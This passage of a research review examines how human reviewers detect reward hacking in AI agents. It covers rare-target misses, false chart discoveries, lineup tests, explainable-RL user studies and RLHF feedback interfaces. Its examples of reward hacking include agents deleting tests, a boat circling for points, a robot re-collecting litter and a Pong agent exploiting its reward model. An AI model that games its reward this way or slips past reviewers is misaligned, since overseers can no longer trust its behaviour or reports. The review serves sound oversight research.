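Baggage screeners and radiologists look for known targets that are rarely present. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how this rarity affects searches. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect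 with letters, road hazards and mammograms, and among trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as students.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain the result with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell targets from non-targets from how much evidence they demand before reporting one. In the simplest version, each display gives the viewer an amount of evidence that varies randomly around one average when a target is present and around a lower average when it is absent. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity $d'$ (not the detection rate $d$ used earlier). The viewer reports a target when the evidence exceeds a threshold $t$, measured from the midpoint between the averages. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the error rates are

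$$P(\text{miss}) = \Phi\!\left(t - \tfrac{d'}{2}\right), \qquad P(\text{false alarm}) = \Phi\!\left(-t - \tfrac{d'}{2}\right).$$

A viewer who wants as many correct answers as possible should set the threshold according to the base rate $p$:

$$t = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Suppose a viewer has a sensitivity of 3. When half the displays contain a target, the viewer's best threshold is 0, and they miss about 7% of targets. When only 1% of displays contain a target, the best threshold rises to about 1.5, and the viewer misses 51% of targets even though their sensitivity is the same. Because almost every display is empty, demanding stronger evidence prevents many false alarms and adds only a few misses. The people in Wolfe's experiment were less extreme than this hypothetical viewer.

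The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at a base rate of 1% returns to 0. A supervisor of a training run is closer to this case, since a false alarm wastes some reading time while a missed hack may shape the finished model. But a reviewer who has read a hundred honest transcripts in a row may still gradually adopt the high threshold.

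The rarity effect would only modestly reduce a reviewer's chance of noticing that a hack exists, provided the misses are independent. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer who reads 300 random transcripts but misses 30% of the hacks in them still has an 88% chance of finding at least one, compared with 95% for a reviewer who misses none. The effect would do more damage to an estimate of how common the hack is, which would come out 30% too low. If a reviewer doesn't recognize a certain trick at all, reading more transcripts will not help.

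Besides applying a higher threshold, people give up sooner when targets are rare, which also causes misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people's searches at base rates of 10% and 50% and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. The attention of people who review many routine transcripts probably wanders too.

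The effect may be weaker for reviewers who never learn what they missed. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and on diseased blood cells in which rarity made people more cautious only when they received feedback on their answers. When people sort single items into categories without feedback, the shift can reverse, so that they begin to count borderline cases as examples of a category become rare. Reading transcripts one at a time resembles that sorting task, and reviewers seldom receive feedback, so some might start to flag harmless shortcuts as hacks as real hacks become rarer.

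Most attempts to get people to miss fewer rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forcing people to wait before they answer and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they had not looked at. Having two people search has had mixed results. Planted targets with feedback help, mainly when they resemble the real ones, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in one experiment they also increased false alarms.

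Another remedy looks promising for agent logs. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled a target instead of deciding whether a target was present, and the rarity effect disappeared. The method would not work at an airport, because every bag would raise an alarm, but a reviewer could pick the most suspicious transcript in each batch and read it closely, which takes only time. However, the effect came back when other researchers added a second question, whether the chosen item really was a target. Close reading would have to answer that question more reliably than a second glance did in that experiment.

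### Patterns that are not there

Charts also lead people to see patterns that don't exist. In 2018, Emanuel Zgraggen and colleagues gave 28 people visual analysis software and datasets whose true relationships the researchers knew, then checked the insights the participants reported. Up to 60% of those insights were false, according to *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023).

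Part of the explanation is that people look at many charts and remember the striking ones. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an analyst who checks 100 possible correlations, of which 10 are real. The test detects a real correlation 80% of the time and wrongly reports one 5% of the time when none exists. The analyst can expect to find 8 of the real correlations and 4.5 that are due to chance, so more than a third of the discoveries are wrong. Zhao and colleagues also ran a small study in which almost no participants tested whether a difference they saw in a chart was larger than chance would produce.

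Zhao and colleagues conclude that software should treat most charts as hypothesis tests. In their system, a chart of the whole dataset does not count as a test. Once the user filters the data, the system by default counts the chart as a test of whether the filter makes a difference, and it requires stronger evidence as the tests add up. Users can override this default.

*VizRec* (De Stefani, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) extends the argument to software that automatically searches for interesting charts. A program that compares thousands of charts in a few seconds is almost sure to find a striking one, even in pure noise. The same is true of tools that rank differences between two sets of trajectories. If a tool compares two identical checkpoints on 200 clusters of actions and flags any difference that would arise by chance 5% of the time, it will flag about ten clusters.

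Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, agree that easy exploration can lead people to unsupported conclusions, but describe the problem differently. They argue that people looking at a chart compare it with what they would expect to see if their current understanding were right. Because a surprise is a failure of that understanding, they don't treat exploring data and testing ideas as separate stages. They want software to help users state their expectations and to show what the data would look like if those expectations were right. Counting the charts a user views doesn't do this, because the count doesn't show what the user expected from each one.

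The dispute matters less for reward hacking than for most science, because a reviewer can usually check a suspicion directly. If a cluster seems to contain deleted tests, the reviewer can open a transcript and see whether the agent deleted one. This requires no significance test, and a false lead takes only a few minutes to rule out. But a claim about rates, such as "the new checkpoint cheats more than the old one", is a general statement about the policy, and a reviewer who reaches it after browsing fifty charts should distrust it.

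Analysts often guard against this by setting aside part of the data and testing their discoveries on it. De Stefani and colleagues object that this leaves less data for finding real effects, and that the reserved part can be used for only one test without correcting for multiple tests. People who supervise training are better placed because they can usually rerun a saved checkpoint to collect new trajectories.

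### Hiding the real chart among decoys

The lineup protocol tests a visual impression without requiring a formula chosen in advance. Buja and colleagues proposed it, and Correll and colleagues adapted it for their experiment. Software hides the chart of the real data among decoys generated by chance alone, and someone who has not seen the real chart picks the one that looks different. With 20 charts, a person who sees no real difference has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one, which matches the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

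Several viewers make the test stricter. If $K$ people choose independently, the probability that at least $x$ of them pick the real chart by luck is

$$\sum_{i=x}^{K} \binom{K}{i}\left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^{i}\left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{K-i}.$$

The chance that three out of five people pick the real chart from a lineup by guessing is about 0.1%. Each person should see different decoys, because one odd-looking decoy could mislead them all in the same way. Koonchanok and colleagues cite research in which people reading lineups sometimes outperformed conventional statistical tests.

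Good decoys are hard to make. If they are too simple, the real chart stands out for uninteresting reasons and the viewer becomes overconfident. Suppose a reviewer has a map that shows where two checkpoints' actions differ. Software could make 19 decoys by repeatedly shuffling the labels "old" and "new" and redrawing the map. It would have to shuffle the labels between whole trajectories, because actions within a trajectory tend to resemble each other. Shuffling the labels of individual actions would make the decoys unnaturally even, so the real map would stand out even if the two checkpoints behaved alike.

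A lineup would also be pointless for checkpoints far apart in training, since training is supposed to change behavior enough that anyone could pick out the real map. It would be more useful when the difference is hard to see, as with neighboring checkpoints or the same model under two prompts. Even then, a correct pick shows that the behavior differs but not whether the difference is a hack.

### Drawing the expected pattern first

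Koonchanok and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, asking people to state what they expect before they see the data. Participants answered questions about everyday matters, such as how a programmer's income relates to their free time. Some first tilted a line on an empty chart to show the trend they expected and moved a slider to show how unsure they were. All participants then saw a scatterplot and described what they thought the true relationship was. The researchers had generated the points from known models and deliberately made some of the samples misleading.

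People who drew their expectation first gave 21% more correct answers and made about 12% fewer false discoveries. A second experiment added displays of how uncertain the sample was and how well it fitted the person's expectation, but these produced no further improvement.

The questions suited the remedy because the researchers chose topics of common knowledge and asked 40 other people for their beliefs when building the models, so participants' own beliefs were usually accurate. A reviewer's expectations may be less accurate. Someone who believes that training is going well might draw a steady improvement, see one in the chart and feel confirmed even though the agent is cheating. Koonchanok and colleagues also suggest that people may become anchored to what they drew.

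Their result also seems to conflict with the gorilla experiment, in which having a hypothesis made people notice less, but the two experiments measured different errors. Koonchanok and colleagues asked about a relationship that participants were already looking at, and stating a belief made participants harder to fool. Yanai and Lercher hid something that nobody had asked about. A prediction might therefore protect a reviewer from false alarms but also narrow their search. To get that protection without narrowing the search, a reviewer could explore the overview freely first, then write down predictions before collecting fresh trajectories to check what they found.

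### Which results carry over to agent behavior

People notice an anomaly most easily when it takes up much of the display and adds something visible, such as a spike. A hack that removes something, such as the failed test runs an honest agent would have produced, is likely to be harder to see, as gaps were for Correll and colleagues' participants. Anomalies are also easier to notice when the display's settings suit them and the viewer has normal examples nearby for comparison. People are less likely to notice an anomaly when they have a narrow assignment or after a long run of uneventful cases.

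The effect of chart settings should carry over almost unchanged to charts of AI behavior, because it depends on how the software draws the data. A histogram with too few bins hides a gap whether the numbers are body weights or episode lengths. Designers can test this by adding known hacks to a log and seeing whether the chart changes.

Narrow attention probably affects reviewers too, since it appears in videos, scatterplots and scans, and among experts as well as novices. How strongly it affects them is less clear. The 83% of radiologists who missed the gorilla were looking for something small and bright in a display that changed as they scrolled, and they had no reason to expect an animal. Engineers who review agents in 2026 know that models cheat, and many of them are looking for cheating, so what they miss is more likely to be an unfamiliar kind of it.

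Findings about rare targets are the hardest to apply to reviewing transcripts. A person can find a letter T among Ls by its shape in a few seconds, but a reviewer has to recognize a hack by its meaning, sometimes after reading pages of plausible explanation. An overview could also change how often a reviewer sees hacks. If 1% of all transcripts contain a hack and the overview leads the reviewer to a cluster where 10% do, the higher rate might keep them alert. But 10% still counts as rare in these experiments, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% of targets at that rate or below.

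## Experiments on whether people can tell what a trained agent is pursuing

A reviewer who notices odd behavior still has to work out what the agent is pursuing. A boat that turns back before the finish line may have lost its way, or it may have found a better source of reward. Researchers have tested how well people can tell what trained agents are pursuing, mostly in simple games, where the researchers choose the reward and so know the right answer. None of the experiments counted how many reward hacks people caught, but they measured skills needed to catch them.

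### Guessing an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, each for a different reward. The first earned reward for each dot it ate, the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts that each pill briefly makes edible, and the third for each moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost reward for each moment it stayed alive, so its best policy was to die as quickly as possible. A designer could accidentally produce an agent like the fourth by subtracting a little reward at each step to try to make it hurry.

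The researchers recruited 100 people online and asked each 16 questions. Each question showed one moment in a game with a display meant to explain the agent's decision, and the participant picked one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Some displays were short clips of what the agent did in a similar situation during training. Others showed the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, a sentence naming its next action, or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influence the next action.

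| Display | Correct answers | Answers rated confident or very confident | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so only the clips clearly helped. Even with clips, accuracy ranged from 40.5% for the agent that ate dots to 69.3% for the one that ate pills and ghosts. When people watched clips of the agent that had learned to die, they identified its goal correctly in 45 of 100 answers, and in 21 they said it was trying to survive.

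When shown reward forecasts, people identified the dying agent about half the time and did little better than chance on the others. Only the dying agent forecast negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the sign of the forecast. The sign would not expose a reward hack, because an agent that cheats forecasts high rewards, as an honest one does.

When people saw only the next action, they chose survival as the agent's goal 144 times out of 400 and losing a life 86 times, where an even spread would be 100 for each goal. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is doing something sensible. The evidence is thin, because people chose the equally sensible goal of eating pills and ghosts only 59 times. If the bias is real, it would lead reviewers to interpret ambiguous behavior as what the designers wanted.

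Saliency maps misled people, whose most common answer was wrong for all four goals. They seem to have assumed that the network used each part of the screen as a human player would.

These displays explain single decisions, so the low scores don't show that overviews of many trajectories fail. The experiment also had no group that watched whole games, which might have done better than any of the four groups tested. The task differed from a reviewer's too, because participants had a list of four goals that included the right one, whereas a reviewer knows the reward and has to discover how the agent earns it. The result does suggest that people learn more about a goal from a stretch of behavior than from an explanation of one move.

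### Feeling sure and being right

Across all four displays, participants were confident or very confident in 54% of their answers. They got 38% of those right, compared with 31% of the rest. Confidence was a somewhat useful guide to accuracy with clips but a poor one with next-action sentences. When participants were very confident in an answer based on the sentences, they were right only 21% of the time, even though they rated the sentences almost as easy to understand as the clips (3.50 against 3.56 out of 5).

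Thinking longer helped only a little, and participants' age, education and knowledge of AI were weak predictors of how well they did. The study's design may explain some of the overconfidence. Several participants said that the task or the displays confused them, and the researchers did not check whether people were still paying attention late in the survey. Engineers who know their own agent might also judge their own understanding more accurately. Even so, a reviewer's report that a display made an agent's goal clear is only weak evidence that the reviewer understood the goal.

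### What a highlights video leaves out

A policy summary gives a broader view by showing how an agent behaves in a selected set of situations. The usual benchmark in this research is HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018 to make the kind of highlights video described earlier.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the rule for choosing moments. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with distant rewards counting for less. The importance of the situation is

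$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the gap between the best and the worst action available. Near a cliff edge the gap is large, and on an empty road it is small.

This rule can leave out a reward hack. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for each piece of litter it puts in a bin and has learned to tip the bin out and collect the same litter again. The table gives invented estimates for two moments.

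| Moment | Expected reward of each action | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a full bin | tip it out 40, sweep elsewhere 39, wait 38.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| At the top of a staircase | turn left 40, turn right 40, go forward 0 | 40 | 0 |

The hack consists of tipping out the bin, but the gap in total reward between the robot's possible actions at that point is tiny, because it could tip the bin out a moment later for almost the same total. A five-clip video would instead show the robot avoiding stairs, and a viewer would conclude that it was careful.

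For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues instead measured the gap between the best and second-best actions, because the game has redundant actions that the agents ignored and always valued low. With that formula, the hack in the example outranks the staircase, so the choice of formula can determine whether a reviewer sees the hack. The Pac-Man version also skipped moments that closely resembled others in the video. This adds variety but removes repetition, which was the clearest sign that something was wrong with the circling boat.

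The estimates can also be wrong. *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, by Groß, Klauck and colleagues, describes driving agents whose true values could not fall below −100 but whose networks produced estimates below −1,500. Errors could also hide a hack. If the cleaning robot wrongly gives every action near a faulty litter sensor the same value, the gap is zero and the video skips the sensor, even if one of those actions makes it count litter that doesn't exist. Even accurate estimates cover only the proxy reward. If the reward ignores broken vases, the harm of breaking one does not affect the robot's estimates.

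Other selection rules might do better on rare hacks. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment with 82 people and 11 kinds of summary, including some that showed only frequent situations, only infrequent ones, or only ones where the agent was uncertain what to do. A video of infrequent situations would be better for finding a hack the agent seldom uses, while a video of frequent ones would be better for finding one it repeats often, like the boat's. A reviewer who doesn't know how common the hack is would need both.

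### How much people learn from summaries

Septon and colleagues tested whether summaries help people see what an agent values. They trained driving agents and Pac-Man agents with different priorities, such as speed over keeping to the right-hand lane, and asked people which of two sources of reward each agent valued more, or whether it was indifferent. Some participants saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and others saw random moments. After screening, 127 people judged driving agents and 159 judged Pac-Man agents. People judged the Pac-Man agents better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random moments, but there was no significant difference for the driving agents.

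A display called reward decomposition helped more in both games. It splits the agent's expected reward into its sources and draws a bar for each. One driving agent got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw only video clips ranked its priorities correctly 18% to 26% of the time, which is no better than guessing among three answers. Those who saw bars were right 44% of the time with random moments and 55% with HIGHLIGHTS moments. People in the driving experiment were about equally confident whichever display they saw, so those with less useful displays didn't realize they were missing information.

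For the circling boat, the bars would probably be revealing, with a tall one for hitting green blocks and almost nothing for finishing the race. They would not help with a coding agent that gets all its reward for passing tests, because it would have only one bar. The designers also have to build the split into the agent's training, since ordinary training combines all the sources of reward into one number.

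People also have to work out what the agent does in situations that the summary leaves out. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, showed 147 people a summary of an agent's actions and asked them to predict its actions in other situations. In a task about choosing drugs for HIV patients, people were right 33% to 45% of the time, depending on the summary, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a grid of colored squares, they were right 37% to 38% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

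Scores varied widely with participants' strategies. Some participants copied the agent's action from the most similar example, and others first worked out the agent's goal. In the colored grid, the 20 people who described working out the goal scored 66%, while the 11 who described copying scored 27%. Participants chose their own strategies, so those who looked for a goal may have been more able to begin with. The result still suggests asking reviewers to write down what goal the agent seems to be pursuing before they judge whether its behavior is acceptable.

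### Showing where two agents disagree

Separate videos of two agents can look alike even if the agents behave differently, because both videos tend to show the same critical moments, such as reaching the goal or dodging a car. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, built summaries from the moments when two agents would act differently. Their program lets one agent control the game and checks at each step which action the other would choose. When the choices differ, the program lets the second agent follow its own choice for a few steps, records the result and then returns the game to the point where the choices differed.

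This produces far more disagreements than anyone can watch, so the program ranks them by how far apart the two agents end up. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the situations the two agents reach, the importance of a disagreement is

$$|V(s_1) - V(s_2)|,$$

where $V$ adds up both agents' estimates of how good a situation is, after putting the estimates on a common scale. A disagreement that soon stops mattering, such as whether to pass a car on the left or the right, gets a low rank.

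In one experiment, 74 people compared agents that played Frogger, a game in which the player guides a frog across a road and a river. The strongest agent scored about 110,000 points on average, and the other two scored about half as much. For all three pairs of agents, participants who saw disagreement videos picked the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos. Several people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the strongest agent was indecisive, apparently because of a single clip in which its frog hopped back and forth between logs.

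The advantage was smaller when 45 people judged which of two driving agents prioritized a trait more, such as speed or distance from other cars. People did significantly better with disagreement videos for one of the two pairs of agents, mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS video of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. In both experiments, people were about equally confident with both kinds of video.

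A reviewer would naturally compare a late checkpoint with an early one. If only the late cleaning robot has learned to tip out the bin, the two checkpoints will choose different actions beside every full bin. The ranking still relies on the agents' own estimates, so a clip of this difference might be left out of the final video. If both checkpoints tip out the bin, there would be no difference to show.

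Participants in the Frogger experiment also had an easier task than a reviewer does, because the agents differed in skill. The agents also differed in skill in *From Actions to Words* (2025), which asked people to match videos or written summaries to a goal-directed agent, a short-sighted agent and an agent that acted at random. An agent that hacks its reward can be highly skilled, and skill makes it look better in such comparisons.

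*ASQ-IT* (2023) describes a tool that lets people choose what to watch by searching an agent's behavior for video clips. Its designers tested it on faulty driving agents, including one that sometimes tried to hit other cars, and asked participants to form and check ideas about the fault. Eight people used the tool and five used HIGHLIGHTS. The study can show how people search, but the groups were too small to establish much about which tool exposes more faults.

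### When the agent's objective differs from the user's

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring false reassurance. Participants judged the routes of a delivery robot that had to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. Each participant received a price for each of these and had to say whether the robot's route was the best one available at those prices. The robot had planned with the participant's prices in half of the scenarios and with different prices in the other half. It computed its routes with a planning program rather than learning them by trial and error, but the participants' task would have been the same either way.

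About half of the 99 participants whose answers counted saw only the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The others also saw one to three alternative routes with an explanation of the tradeoff. For example, the robot's explanation might be that another route was five minutes shorter but would cause 0.4 more collisions on average.

People were worse at judging routes when the robot's priorities differed from theirs. Their estimated odds of a correct answer were 0.36 times as high as when the priorities matched, but they were about as confident. The explanations multiplied the estimated odds of a correct answer by about 3.8.

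| | Approves a route that fits their priorities | Rejects a route that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% | 44% |
| With explanations | 89% | 75% |

Without explanations, a typical participant approved more than half of the bad routes. If half of all robots have the wrong priorities, such a participant's approval lowers the chance that a robot has them only from 50% to about 45%. Approval from a typical participant who saw explanations lowers it to about 22%. People without explanations still rated their confidence at about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4.

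The mismatch was hard to see in this task because people had to realize that a better route existed before they could reject the one shown, and without the explanations they had to find it themselves. A reviewer who sees only what an agent did has the same difficulty. Displaying an honest solution to the same task beside the agent's behavior might help, because the reviewer would not have to work out the alternative.

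However, the explanations compared routes only on the three things participants already knew mattered. A reward hack often damages something nobody thought to measure. If the robot had saved time by blocking a fire door, the comparison would have listed the time saved but not the blocked door.

### Overviews of driving agents

Gros, Groß and colleagues, in *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*, compared people who had an overview with people who did not. Their agent drove through a grid of streets with traffic, ice and broken road. The overview marked each place on the map with colored rings that showed how often the agent had crashed there or come within one, two or three steps of a crash. Users could filter these situations and open the full record of any drive.

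The researchers gave half of 68 students this tool and the other half a plain display of the same drives. In one part of the study, students had 20 minutes to classify seven situations, for instance as an avoidable accident or one the agent narrowly prevented. Students with the tool did somewhat better on most questions, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

In the other part, which was closer to a reviewer's work, the students had 30 minutes to find and explain their own example of each type of situation. Those with the tool gave about 15% more correct answers than those with the plain display and correctly explained 90% of them, which Gros and colleagues describe as a 22% improvement. Both results were statistically significant. An overview may therefore help more when people have to search a log than when someone has already shown them the relevant case.

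This is evidence that such tools help people find known kinds of problems. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the overview, because the tool also displayed speeds, highlighted dangerous moments and drew likely collision paths, all of which the plain display lacked. The designers had also decided in advance to focus on crashes. An agent that earned reward by driving safely around the block forever would leave the crash map almost empty, and a reviewer might take that as a sign that the agent was behaving well.

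Groß and colleagues tested a different overview of a simpler driving game. They drew a small symbol, or glyph, at every position on the track to show how the agent rated each of its nine possible actions. They stacked glyphs to compare several checkpoints. Twenty people who knew about reinforcement learning correctly answered 84% of multiple-choice questions about the agents' weaknesses. They were also asked where an agent had become worse with more training. They correctly identified 80% of the regions when choosing from a list, and 95% of their answers were right when they had to find regions themselves.

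The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the glyphs added. Their main strength is that they let users see what an agent would do in places it seldom visits, because the game is small enough for the software to evaluate hundreds of thousands of combinations of position and speed in a few seconds. In one example, the glyphs showed that a fully trained agent stood still at several positions where an earlier checkpoint had driven toward the goal. A coding agent can encounter an almost unlimited variety of files and commands, so no display could cover its possible behavior in the same way.

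Overviews of frequent behavior can mislead when several agents work together, because the task sequences most likely for each agent separately may not combine into what the team usually does. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compares a summary of the team's most common joint plans with a set of flowcharts, one for each agent, that highlight the agent's most likely sequence of tasks. People answered questions about coordination better with the joint plans but showed only a limited preference for them, perhaps because flowcharts were more familiar.

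### Demonstrations and trust ratings

Most tools for explaining trained agents have had less testing than this. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included user studies. Designers more often demonstrate a tool on examples or ask a few users what they think of it.

DQNViz, an early system for analyzing agents that play Atari games, links charts of a whole training run to the agent's movements in single games. Its designers evaluated it through case studies with deep learning experts. Such studies can show that a tool makes a pattern visible to someone who knows how to use it, but not how often other users would find the pattern or what the experts would have found by watching the games instead.

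In *VISITOR*, Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) observed eight experts using a system that combines a map of game situations with reward charts and replays. The experts rated its suitability for analyzing a single agent at 6 out of 7. All eight found the critical events in the game Breakout, but only two of the five who analyzed the submarine game Seaquest realized that the agent had to collect divers before it could refill its oxygen. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the system helped or hindered them.

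The experts' working methods are more informative than the ratings. They used the reward chart to decide where to look, and often neglected or misread the map until the researchers encouraged them to use it. The map did help two experts discover the agent's habit of surfacing for oxygen. But reviewers who rely on the reward chart to decide what to inspect could miss a hack, since reward hacking can raise the reward as steadily as doing the intended task.

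PolicyExplainer lets users ask an agent why it took an action, why it did not take another, and when it takes a certain action. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues had ten computer science students compare its visual answers with written ones. The students found the visual answers easier to understand and said they inspired more trust. The students also interpreted the explanations correctly, but that doesn't show whether they could tell a good policy from a bad one.

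Another part of the study came closer to that question. The researchers trained a robot to carry one box at a time, though it had room for two, and asked the students to explore the system as supervisors looking for unexpected behavior. All ten found the robot interesting because it didn't behave as they expected, and said the explanations helped them understand it. No one used the written explanations in this part, so it provides no comparison with them.

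Mishra and colleagues also describe an imaginary user, Gary, who wants to check that a taxi agent behaves as he expects. Gary examines one of its 500 possible situations closely, sees the taxi move toward its passenger, and feels reassured. He would have seen the same thing if the taxi cheated in one of the other 499, so greater trust is useful only if people trust good agents more than bad ones.

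## Experiments in which people guide training through an overview

In the experiments described so far, people's judgments did not change the agent. Some systems do train the agent on such judgments, so a reviewer who mistakes a hack for success teaches the agent to repeat it. Researchers have also built overviews for people who give this feedback, but have tested the overviews mainly by how well the trained agent performs.

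### Training from human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network called a reward model learned from the answers to score clips. If $\hat R(A)$ is the total reward the model gives clip $A$, the method assumes that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

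$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}.$$

If the reward model scores one clip 1 point higher than another, people should prefer that clip 73% of the time. If the difference is 3 points, they should prefer it 95% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's answers. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn reward from the model, and the changing policy supplies new clips to compare. With about 700 comparisons, simulated robots learned most tasks nearly as well as they did from the tasks' coded rewards.

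The reward model is itself a proxy, so a policy can hack it. In one test, Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, made by a program instead of people. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the game repeated the same volley endlessly. They concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy changes.

### Comparing groups instead of pairs

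A person who compares one pair of clips at a time cannot tell what else the agent does. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that shows all the clips from a round of training and lets the reviewer compare whole groups.

The software first measures how much each pair of clips differs. A clip of a robot is a sequence of states, each a list of joint angles and positions. Two robots can make the same hop at different speeds, so the software uses dynamic time warping, which stretches the sequences until similar moments line up. If $d(x_i, y_j)$ is the difference between state $i$ of one clip and state $j$ of the other, the smallest total difference up to that point is

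$$D(i,j) = d(x_i, y_j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

Suppose one robot's height goes 0, 0, 1, 2 and another's goes 0, 1, 2, 2. Comparing the heights step by step gives a total difference of 2, but after warping the difference is 0, because the second robot makes the same movement one step sooner.

The software then builds a hierarchy by starting with single clips and repeatedly merging the most similar groups until one group contains everything. A radial chart shows the hierarchy, with a segment for each clip on the inner ring and increasingly large groups on the outer rings. Clicking a segment plays its clips beside those of a second group. The reviewer can remove clips that don't belong before choosing the better group. Colored lines across the middle of the chart show past comparisons, and gray lines show suggested ones.

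Kompatscher and colleagues chose the hierarchy over a t-SNE map because it provides ready-made groups of several sizes. On a t-SNE map, a reviewer would have had to find the clusters and draw around them, and the map's distortions could have misled them. In ten test cases, the hierarchy's groups also contained clips with more similar true rewards than the groups a program found on t-SNE maps. This similarity matters because a single verdict on a group makes sense only if all its clips deserve it.

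The software turns each verdict into pairwise labels for the reward model. For groups of $m$ and $n$ clips, it draws $\max(m,n)$ pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. In the earlier *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) asked users to rank clusters of still images on a t-SNE map. They turned every possible pair across two clusters into a label, which for groups of 8 and 5 would give 40 labels instead of 8. When Kompatscher and colleagues used every pair, their policies often stopped improving while their behavior was still mediocre.

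Three reward models that start from different random settings compare the groups, and the gray lines mark the comparisons they disagree about most. If all three confidently rate a hack highly, they disagree little, so the software is unlikely to suggest it for review.

The chart also hides the predicted rewards so that they cannot influence the reviewer's preferences. But a reviewer looking for hacks would want to watch the clips with the highest predicted reward first, because they show what training is about to reinforce. An interface could serve both purposes by revealing the predictions after the reviewer has answered.

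### Simulated reviewers

The study's main result is that interactive comparison increased the trained policies' reward by 69.34% over pairwise comparison. This result comes from a simulation in which programs stood in for reviewers on six simple control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward. One program judged pairs of clips that the software suggested, and another judged suggested groups. The third simulated a person exploring the chart by choosing its own groups, spread from low to high true reward. All three based their answers on the true rewards plus some random error.

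| Simulated reviewer | Average number of labels | Gain over suggested pairs | Average score with equal numbers of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested pairs | 400 | none | 0.582 |
| Suggested groups | 1,209 | 41.3% (not significant) | −0.003 |
| Groups chosen by true reward | 690 | 69.34% (significant) | 0.920 |

The percentages are differences on a normalized scale that combines the six tasks, so they don't mean that every agent earned 69% more reward. The average reward rose from 92 to 603 for a walking robot but only from 762 to 770 in a grid world.

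When Kompatscher and colleagues gave each program the same number of labels, interactive comparison no longer had a statistically significant advantage over pairs (p = 0.078). Suggested groups did significantly worse than suggested pairs. Comparing groups therefore seems to help by producing more labels, while how useful each label is depends on which groups the reviewer chooses.

The third program chose groups using their true rewards, which a real reviewer cannot see. The simulation therefore estimates how much well-chosen comparisons help, but it doesn't test whether people can use the chart to choose them. The programs were also impossible to deceive. They made random errors, but they would not have consistently preferred the robot that put its hand in front of the camera, because its true reward was low.

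### Ten experts

Kompatscher and colleagues also tested the interface on ten people with at least a year of experience in reinforcement learning. Each trained the one-legged robot twice, once with pairs and once with the overview, and half an hour of training came first. With each tool, they gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds, and the software retrained the agent after each round. The researchers told them to follow the software's suggestions about two-thirds of the time when using the overview.

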